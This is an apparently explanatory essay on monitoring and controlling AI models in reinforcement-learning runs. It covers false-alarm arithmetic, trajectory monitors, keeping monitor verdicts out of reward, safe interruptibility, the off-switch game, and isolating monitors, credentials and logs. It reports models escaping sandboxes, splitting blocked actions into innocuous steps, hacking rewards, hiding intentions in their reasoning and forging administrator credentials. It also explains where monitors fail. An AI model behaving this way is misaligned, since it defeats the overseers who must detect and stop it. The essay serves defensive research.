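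Researchers have also tried to build detectors without examples of misconduct. In 2024 Anthropic tested one on a model that had been deliberately trained to write insecure code under certain conditions. The detector used the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others almost perfectly. It remained unclear whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally in training.

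OpenAI is also unsure whether its own classifiers detect unknown forms of misalignment, and is still evaluating them. OpenAI's *Research and releases*, an index of its research posts, summarises a finding that models appear to draw on several overlapping processes when they reason about how a task will be monitored or rewarded. A classifier that measures a single direction in the activations could detect some of these processes and miss others. Every training update also changes the network whose activations the classifier learned to read, so engineers need to retest the classifier during the run and retrain it if its accuracy drops.

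### Ten serious episodes in a million

Because serious misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a run generates a million episodes a day, ten of them serious. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. A reviewer then reads every flagged episode, recognises 90 per cent of the serious ones among them and wrongly confirms 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones.

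| | Serious episodes | Harmless episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated in a day | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 8.55 | about 50 |

People receive about 59 alerts a day, of which roughly one in seven is real. The classifier alone would have sent them about 10,000 a day, with fewer than one in a thousand real. The reviewer makes the workload manageable, but it also dismisses some serious episodes that the classifier caught. Together, the two stages catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of serious episodes and miss 14.5 per cent, or about three every two days.

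The example assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged episodes as on others. But harmless episodes that the classifier wrongly flags may also look suspicious to the reviewer, and there would then be more than 50 false alarms.

OpenAI sends frontier RL episodes directly to the reviewer. On the same figures, the reviewer would then catch nine of the ten serious episodes instead of 8.55, but it would have to read a million episodes instead of 10,000 and would wrongly confirm about 5,000 harmless ones instead of 50. The later layers would have to clear 99 per cent of those 5,000 to bring the number back to 50. This may be a reasonable trade-off for the runs with the greatest potential for harm.

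Elsewhere, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers pass. In the example, the classifier misses one serious episode every two days. A reviewer with a 90 per cent catch rate would find one of these in the sample about every six weeks. The sample does little to stop incidents, but over time it lets OpenAI estimate how much its classifiers miss, which it could not do from the flagged activity alone.

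For comparison, OpenAI described an earlier monitor in March 2026, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that watched its internal coding agents. It had reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports moderate-severity alerts in about 1,000 conversations. That is at most one in 10,000, few enough for people to handle. The alert count does not measure how many serious cases the monitor missed.

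Common accuracy scores can obscure the problem of false alarms. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for a measure called g-mean², which is usually the share of bad cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it passes. The classifier in the example scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. Cutting its false alarms from 10,000 a day to 1,000 would raise the score only to 0.95. OpenAI has since published work on measures to complement g-mean², including a measure of the risk that remains once controls are in place.

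### Reading the whole task

Many controls on AI agents judge one action at a time, but an agent that works for hours or days can do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. In the bug-repair task, a programmer might read a configuration file, connect to a test server or download a folder, but together these actions may amount to copying the hidden answers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company ran into this problem during limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the task's public instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its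 work. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

In another case the model tried to recover other participants' private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. An automated scanner that inspected single commands blocked the attempt, but the model worked around it in steps that each looked acceptable. The model said it was doing this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole record would easily have detected it.

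OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the model's trajectory (all its actions so far) for signs that it is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards, which included further training of the model, caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

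This result depends on how OpenAI rated severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no harm because it timed out. A rating based on what the model attempted would probably have been higher. The replays also could not reproduce each episode exactly, so a safer outcome on a given run may partly reflect chance.

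OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long episodes. An agent that summarises its earlier work may also drop a restriction from the summary, and a reviewer with only the agent's current context would then have no record of the restriction. The layer 2 investigator can avoid this because it can read the transcripts from before the summary.

Even a complete transcript covers only one agent. The agents in the July intrusion left notes for one another on a shared server, and each agent's transcript held only its own part of the exchange. To find such coordination, a laboratory has to compare transcripts across episodes or check them against network logs that cover all the machines.

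### Before the command runs, or afterwards

A monitor that raises an alarm after a command has run can only limit what follows. After its models broke into outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags such an attempt, it blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

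Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them, with changes meant to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an updated classifier.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is more likely to miss rare problems than common ones. If three transcripts in a large collection contain a break-in and a laboratory reviews one transcript in ten, it has a 27 per cent chance of reviewing any of them (1 − 0.9³). Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

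Offline review has advantages too, because the reviewer can take as long as it needs, read the whole episode and search for problems nobody had thought of when the run began. After the incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. They found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own sandbox to reach outside resources, but they found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. A classifier that looks only for escape attempts could miss some of these, because a model can use access that engineers left open by mistake without attacking the sandbox.

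False alarms also do more harm when a monitor blocks actions in real time. Wrongly flagging a finished episode wastes some computing power or a few minutes of someone's attention, whereas wrongly blocking a command ends an honest attempt. With a million episodes a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would end 10,000 honest attempts. Real-time blocking therefore works best for a narrow class of actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo, such as connecting to an outside machine.

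Many monitors fall between these two designs. A monitor OpenAI described in March reviewed coding sessions within 30 minutes of their end. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company saw faster review as a step towards checking actions before they run. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for customers who build on its models. The system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop the conversation when it identifies a potential issue. According to the documentation, a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions.

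| When the monitor acts | Example | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the command runs | Anthropic's classifier | The flagged action and the rest of the task |
| While the agent works | OpenAI's trajectory monitor | The later steps of the same session |
| At the end of a turn | OpenAI's reviewer in frontier RL runs | Further turns and similar episodes |
| After the episode | Offline review of transcripts | A repetition, once someone has fixed the cause |

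Slow review in an RL run also means that the trainer may update the model on an episode before the verdict arrives. If the trainer makes an update every ten minutes, a verdict that arrives half an hour after the episode may come three updates too late. By then, removing the episode from the queue no longer helps, and the laboratory has to decide whether to roll back.

All of these monitors also need information about what the task permits. In a cybersecurity exercise, commands that are allowed against the assigned machine would be an intrusion if the model ran them against a neighbouring one. Anthropic therefore asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to give their monitor the scope of the exercise and to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity. If a run goes beyond that scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise.

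### When the reasoning becomes less informative

The reviewers and investigators work best when a model writes down what it is doing and why. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

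In the spring of 2026 there were encouraging signs for monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents models' difficulty in deliberately shaping their reasoning text as good news. The point came up again in a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, which describes OpenAI's March monitor. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, but one reader objected that this was a weak test because it did not show how the monitor would perform against a model that tried to avoid detection. Someone apparently from OpenAI replied that the model would first have to think of a way to do so, and that for now the monitors should detect that planning.

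That reply is reasonable for models whose reasoning is easy to read, but less so if the reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI and other researchers worry that changes in training procedure, data or scale may make models harder to monitor. Training that penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought is one known danger, and there may be others. OpenAI has since studied how training and architecture affect whether the chain of thought is useful for oversight. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said in August that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring the model's reasoning among the remaining challenges.

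A laboratory might not notice the decline from its alerts. Suppose the reasoning in the example of a million episodes becomes vaguer, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent while its false alarms stay the same. The system then misses 52.5 per cent of serious episodes, up from 14.5 per cent, but daily alerts fall only from 59 to 55 because most of them were already false.

OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across the steps of its RL runs and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A rising count is a good reason to investigate, but a falling count can mean either that the model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour has become harder to detect. To tell which, a laboratory has to measure monitorability separately, on tasks where it already knows what the model did. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

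OpenAI's answer to this weakness is that monitoring is one of four layers of protection, so if one layer fails, the others can still prevent or limit harm. The company relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and it now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. This answer is sound for the sandbox, since network restrictions work the same way whatever the model writes.

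The case for independence is less convincing for the layers inside the monitor. The model reviewer and the investigators all read the chain of thought, so if it becomes less informative, all of them are weakened at once, which is a common-cause failure. The activation classifiers do not need the text while they run, but if engineers labelled the training examples by reading the reasoning, the classifiers will have learned mainly the kinds of misconduct that models used to write about. Network logs are the most independent evidence in the system, but they record only misconduct that crosses the network, so a deleted test or a fabricated result never appears in them.

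thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the July account, raises a broader objection. Finding a problem in use and then fixing its underlying cause can work, the commentary argues, but patching each new symptom over and over only stores up a larger failure. OpenAI did more than patch in this case, since it also trained the model to remember its instructions. Still, the objection applies to any laboratory that answers each incident with another detector, because further training may strengthen the underlying tendency in forms that the detector has never seen.

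## Why the monitor's verdict must not shape the reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. If a monitor's verdict raises or lowers that reward, training teaches the model to satisfy the monitor as well as the grader. The model can do so by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Over many updates, a lack of alerts becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

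Laboratories therefore try to keep the verdicts of some monitors out of the reward, especially monitors that read the chain of thought. As a result, a model that cheats still earns the reward when a monitor only reports the cheating. The rule is also hard to follow, and by May 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had found that they had accidentally broken it.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bug-repair task. Three repair the bug and earn a reward of 1, and three are honest attempts that fail and earn 0. In the other two, the model deletes the failing test. The grader accepts this, so they also earn 1. In one of these, the model writes in its chain of thought that it will delete the test, and the monitor flags the attempt. In the other, it deletes the test without comment, and the monitor misses it.

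If the laboratory scores the flagged attempt as 0, the group's average reward is 4/8. If it drops the attempt, the average of the remaining seven is 4/7. If it leaves the score alone and only reports the cheat to staff, the average is 5/8. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average.

| Treatment of the flagged cheat | Honest success | Honest failure | Flagged cheat | Missed cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
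| Scored zero | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Dropped | +0.43 | −0.57 | no update | +0.43 |
| Only reported | +0.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

If the flagged cheat scores zero, it earns one point less than the unflagged attempt that did the same thing. One update makes the deletion less likely and the other makes it more likely, so their effects on it roughly cancel. But both make the model less likely to admit the deletion in its chain of thought.

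Dropping the flagged attempt shrinks the gap to 0.43 but doesn't close it. It also favors open cheating on tasks the model can't solve, because an honest failure counts against the model while a flagged cheat is dropped.

If the laboratory reports a cheat without changing the reward, open and hidden cheats are rewarded equally, so the model gains nothing by hiding. However, deleting the test then earns the same reward as fixing the bug.

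A simple calculation shows where each choice leads under three assumptions. The share of each type of attempt grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its advantage, the monitor always catches the cheats that the model announces and never the silent ones, and training continues until no honest failures remain.

| | Flagged cheats | Missed cheats | All cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
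| After scoring flagged cheats zero | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| After dropping them | 12.5% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| After only reporting them | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Giving flagged attempts a score of zero stops the alerts completely, but the model still cheats as often as it did at the start. Cheating becomes much more common if the monitor only reports it, but the monitor still catches half of it.

In real training, the model may get better at honest repairs, and some cheats escape the monitor by luck. The model can learn to evade a monitor only if its own behaviour affects the chance of an alert. The clearest example is when the model states in its chain of thought that it is cheating.

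Reporting a cheat without changing its score makes sense only if someone acts on the report. If the laboratory fixes the environment so that deleting a test earns no reward, both cheats stop being rewarded, including the one the monitor missed. The laboratory may also have to roll the model back if earlier updates have strengthened the habit.

Both remedies have worked on real runs. In research OpenAI published in early 2025, an agent in training discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly all its environments. Staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs behind it, and the hacking rate fell sharply both times.

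In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training from the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer. It also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits. The honesty reward shows that when a judgement of conduct is part of the reward, the model can learn to game it, however well meant it is.

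### What interruption does to learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a related problem with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time each job takes. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in and intervened only to protect it from the rain.

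Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't have this effect in the long run, so that it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test problems for learning agents, aims for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption. An agent has reason to switch itself off if doing so gives a return of zero and it expects a negative return from continuing.

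In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the interruption replaces the agent's action and leaves its reward and observations alone. The probability of an action *a* becomes

P(a) = θ I π_INT(a) + (1 − θ I) π(a)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is what it does when interrupted (standing still, for example), and *I* is 1 when the operator calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise. The factor θ is the probability that the agent obeys the call. It starts below 1 so that the agent can still explore situations where people tend to interrupt it, and rises towards 1 over time. The mathematical guarantee therefore requires a button that sometimes fails early in training, which would be unacceptable for stopping a break-in.

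Whether the agent learns to avoid interruption depends on how it learns. Many RL methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action the agent actually takes next

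Q-learning and Sarsa both update their estimate of a step's value toward a target. The target is the reward just received, *r*, plus γ times the value of an action in the next situation, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose that *r* = 0, γ = 0.5, and the best next action is worth 2, but the operator forces a stop worth 0. Q-learning still uses the best action, so its target is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Sarsa uses the forced stop, so its target is 0, and it lowers its estimate of the step that led to the interruption.

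Researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn the best behaviour while the agent follows another. Sarsa is "on-policy" because it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions can therefore permanently distort what Sarsa learns. In their example, one route earns 1 at every step and another earns 0.9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, these rewards add up to 2 and 1.8. If interruptions on the better route force a step without reward at least half the time, its value drops to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to prefer the worse route. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by computing the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

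RL for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in the example of the eight attempts. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, these methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method in this family has an easy fix.

Yudkowsky's 2017 wiki entry *Interruptibility* summarises one candidate, which is to update after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. In the example, the laboratory would give the flagged cheat a reward of 4/7, the average of the other seven attempts. The flagged cheat's advantage would then be zero, which has the same effect as dropping it, and the missed cheat would still have an advantage of 0.43.

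Dropping interrupted attempts can also mislead the agent about the task, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote. Suppose one method always earns 0.5, while another earns 0.8 half the time and is interrupted the other half, earning nothing. The second method averages 0.4. If the laboratory deletes the interrupted attempts, the second method appears to average 0.8, and the agent learns to prefer the method that gets it interrupted.

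Large runs are more complicated because many copies of the model train one shared set of weights. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents that people can interrupt independently. Interrupting some agents may change the behaviour that a central server learns for all of them.

The theory is of limited help against cheating because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward. They study how to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns from that reward. If a grader rewards deleting tests, the reward itself is wrong, and an agent whose learning is unaffected by interruptions will learn to delete tests.

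### Penalising what the model writes

The chain of thought is especially vulnerable to pressure from rewards. A model that cheats and mentions it in its chain of thought can avoid a penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. It would lose the reward for passing the tests if it stopped cheating, but little or nothing if it only stopped mentioning it.

In an experiment from early 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in a model's chain of thought. Most of the cheating continued, and the model learned to hide its intentions. The model is now several generations old, so the exact rates matter little, but the result is the main reason laboratories avoid grading a model's reasoning.

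Later work found that rewards based only on a model's final output can also change its reasoning, so hiding the chain of thought from the grader does not fully protect it. One likely reason is that the same network produces both, so a habit of giving harmless-looking answers can spread to the reasoning. Another is that harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, so rewarding those answers also reinforces that reasoning.

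Some evidence is more reassuring. In October 2025, Anthropic reported on attempts to train models to reason about malicious tasks without detection. Monitoring both the reasoning and the outputs prevented this in the models of the time. OpenAI's finding that models struggle to control their chains of thought is also encouraging, but it concerns deliberate control, and training can remove a telltale sentence even if the model could not have left it out on purpose.

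OpenAI has also found that models reason more about feedback and oversight as training proceeds, which it calls "metagaming". The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model must do it to evade a monitor deliberately. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

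In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly shown chains of thought to some of the language models it used as graders in the RL training of several recent models. It discovered the error after building a system to detect such grading automatically and applying it to past training runs.

The safety organisation Redwood Research saw an early draft of the disclosure and discussed it with OpenAI's staff. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

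OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. The models' monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages, as measured by a score that *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) introduced. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found this score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, various amounts of RL with graded reasoning did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the training of any released model did.

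Redwood Research mostly agrees, saying the analysis removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence rules out a large effect, but the tests could have missed a small one that still mattered.

Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those episodes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 in every million episodes (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score.

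Even fifteen in a million can add up to a lot of training, because frontier runs are enormous. Redwood guesses that this one may have involved ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed 1 per cent of the affected grader's scores, about 1.5 billion tokens of training would have been subject to the pressure. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not exclude a 1 per cent effect, because even graders that never saw the reasoning may disagree with each other more than 1 per cent of the time when their prompts differ slightly.

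Redwood estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar goals. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the chain of thought would reveal most attempts at harmful actions. The main loss would be evidence about the model's aims, and later models trained on its outputs could also learn not to mention such goals. Redwood adds that the disclosure would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, because some of the disclosure's claims rest on evidence that OpenAI did not share.

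Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger share of its training, around 8 per cent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood counts it as at least the second independent incident of this kind at the company. The damage was not necessarily greater, because it depends on how strongly the chain of thought affected the graders' scores.

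Anthropic traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments. It also found other faults in code that had grown messy over time. During the freeze in April, the company added technical protections to the new common specification for rewards and environments. It says these reduce the risk of accidentally training on the chain of thought.

Both companies knew the rule and broke it across several models, so a written policy is not enough. The software should remove the reasoning from each transcript before any grader receives it, and a separate check should confirm the removal. A laboratory could plant a harmless marker phrase in some chains of thought and stop the run if the phrase appears in a grader's input.

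Redwood nevertheless thinks it would be a mistake to focus too heavily on this error. Training on the outputs of earlier models, or habits spreading from answers to reasoning, could plausibly do more to make a chain of thought unreliable than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Redwood worries more that companies unable to prevent a known mistake will make similar ones when their models are more dangerous.

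### When training against a monitor may be worth it

Rewarding cheats is also dangerous. Anthropic's experiment with 80 hackable environments suggests that rewarded cheating can escalate to attacks on outside systems. If a laboratory has thousands of faulty tasks and too few people to repair them, scoring caught cheats as zero may do less harm than rewarding all cheats.

The strength of this argument depends on the catch rate. In the example, honest attempts succeed half the time and score 0.5 on average. If the monitor catches a cheat with probability *d* and a caught cheat scores zero, cheating scores 1 − *d* on average. Cheating therefore scores less than honest work when the monitor catches more than half of all cheats. If a caught cheat scores −1 instead, the average is 1 − 2*d*, and the monitor has to catch only more than 25 per cent.

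But the catch rate does not stay fixed during training. If some cheats are harder to detect, the model shifts towards them and *d* falls. A penalty large enough to discourage cheating in the first week of a run may be too small by the third. The penalty works best when every way of evading the monitor is harder for the model to find than an honest solution.

Training against other misconduct has had mixed results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Special training cut deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced deception. Some of the improvement may therefore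 disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

Banning every monitor from the reward would go too far. A grader that rejects any solution with altered test files is a kind of monitor, and it is the obvious fix for the bug-repair task. It checks the files directly, so the model cannot satisfy it by describing its work differently. A monitor that infers intentions from the chain of thought is much easier to satisfy without behaving well. Laboratories therefore have good reason to include exact checks of what happened in the reward and exclude judgements about the model's reasoning.

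A monitor whose verdict is kept out of the reward still has some influence on training, because engineers repair the faults it reports and leave the ones it misses. This influence is much weaker than that of a monitor inside the reward, because a few dozen human decisions cannot shape a model's behaviour as finely as thousands of automatic updates, and because each repair also removes the reward for similar cheats that the monitor missed.

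The classifier that Anthropic built for its higher-risk RL environments is a compromise. It has to prevent real break-ins, so it cannot let an attempt finish and only report it afterwards. Anthropic has not explained how it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

If Anthropic drops only the blocked attempts, training still rewards successful evasion, as in the example. It could instead discard all eight attempts whenever the classifier blocks one, so that training doesn't reward an undetected escape in the same group. Groups in which the classifier misses every escape would still train the model, so this would reduce the incentive but not remove it. Blocking is probably still worthwhile in these environments, because an attempt that nobody blocks may reach another company's computers. Anthropic would then need to keep testing the classifier on known escape attempts and compare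 its alerts with those of a monitor that has never affected training.

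## Keeping monitors and stop controls out of the model's reach

Keeping a monitor's verdict out of the reward reduces the model's incentive to evade the monitor, but the model may still be able to switch the monitor off, alter its records or block a halt. To prevent this, a laboratory must also keep the systems that watch and stop a run independent of accounts, networks and records that the model can change.

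Drawing on the July intrusion, OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls and advises organisations to assume that models may "attempt to attack the control environment itself". Building a model that accepts being stopped would be simpler, but researchers have found that a machine would have reason to accept this only under conditions that are hard to meet.

### The off-switch game

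A machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would still leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action with value *U* to a human. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what *U* is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

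Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A rational human who knows the true value allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot's choices are then worth:

Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Deferring to the human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Switching itself off: 0

Deferring is best because the human's decision tells the robot something it did not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the advantage of deferring over the next best choice Δ, and prove that with a rational human

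Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

The first term is the expected gain from good actions, and the second is the expected loss from bad ones. In the example, the terms are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4. Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This result improved on earlier work, which had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

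The advantage of deferring disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a rational human. If the human might make a mistake, the robot does better by acting.

Even a robot that is unsure may bypass a human who makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring in the example is worth 8 − 12*e*, and the robot prefers to act once *e* exceeds one third. If the robot instead gives the good outcome a probability of 99 per cent, acting is worth 9.7, and the robot prefers to bypass the human once she errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch.

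People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the same paper also models a human who allows the action with probability

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, and a larger β means more random decisions. With β = 10, deferring in the example is worth about 5.4, still more than acting. With β = 20 it is worth 3.9, so the robot acts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, the choice depends on just five statistics.

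Real supervisors also lack information, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds this problem to the theory. In the example, deferring is worth only 2 if the supervisor cannot tell good actions from bad ones and presses the switch at random half the time. An engineer looking at an unfamiliar alert in the middle of the night may not judge much better than that supervisor.

The theory's main weakness when applied to training runs is that it assumes the machine's goal is what is best for the human. RL does not guarantee that a language model will have this goal. If the model's goal is reward, a halt only means that the episode ends without reward, however good the human's reasons. The theory also predicts that a machine will defer least when it is certain, although people most need to stop a machine when it is both certain and wrong.

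A stop should therefore not depend on the model's consent. In the game, this means taking away the robot's option of acting without permission. Then even a robot that is certain of +10 and faces an error-prone human does better by asking, which is worth 10(1 − *e*), than by switching itself off. The robot could still try to mislead the human, which the simple game leaves out. Training models to accept interruption is worthwhile as an extra protection.

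### Separate accounts

Every program runs under an account whose permissions determine which files the program can change and which other programs it can stop. If a monitor shares the agent's account, the agent can stop it, perhaps by accident. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to stop every program it had permission to stop, which would have included any monitor running under its account.

Giving the agent and the monitor separate accounts helps only if the agent cannot get into the monitor's account. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore reduced standing access, meaning permissions that an account holds even when no one is using them. Anthropic did so for both people and programs on the systems that hold its model weights and customer data, and OpenAI did so in its research environment. If an engineer needs administrator rights for two hours a week, granting them only for those hours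 reduces the time in which an intruder could steal them from 168 hours a week to two.

Shared credentials are another weakness. OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same credential for its package server, and agents found a way to use it to gain administrator rights. A shared credential is also hard to withdraw, because revoking it to stop one suspicious run cuts off every other run that uses it. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July, but on 19 July agents recovered a signing key that earlier activity had left on the server and used it to make a new administrator credential. Deleting a rogue account does little if an intruder can still use such a key to create another.

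The systems that issue credentials therefore need at least as much protection as the monitor. The agents that broke into OpenAI's research cluster that day also gained access to tokens for its secrets store and for the service that controls account permissions. An agent with enough rights over that service could give itself permission to stop a monitor, even one running under a separate account.

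### Separate network paths

A sandbox without internet access can still reach the internet through an internal service that has access. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It also uses technical controls to prevent workloads, and any services they compromise, from changing their own network boundaries. In July, agents had used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. These load balancers may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

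Anthropic blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. The identity checks also protect monitoring, since a compromised program could otherwise impersonate the monitor and report that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI has gone further and removed live internet access from frontier training. Agents use browsers and other tools in an "offline world" of stored web pages and can communicate only with authorised agents, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports.

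A monitor needs its own connection out of the cluster to send alerts. After the July intrusion, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its own testing agents later found vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the restrictions, but any connection engineers use to watch a run could also give the model a way out of the cluster.

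One-way links would reduce this risk for metrics and logs. The machine hosting the sandbox would send its records to a collector that never replies, so nothing could come back along that path. An agent could still try to smuggle data out in the records. Authentication requires a reply, so it needs a separate barrier.

### Logs the model cannot rewrite

An append-only log accepts new records but does not let the programs that write to it change or delete old ones. The collector that keeps the log should run on a different machine, under an account that no workload can use, and receive each record as the event happens. To make tampering visible, it can store a fingerprint with each record *r*, computed from that record and the previous fingerprint:

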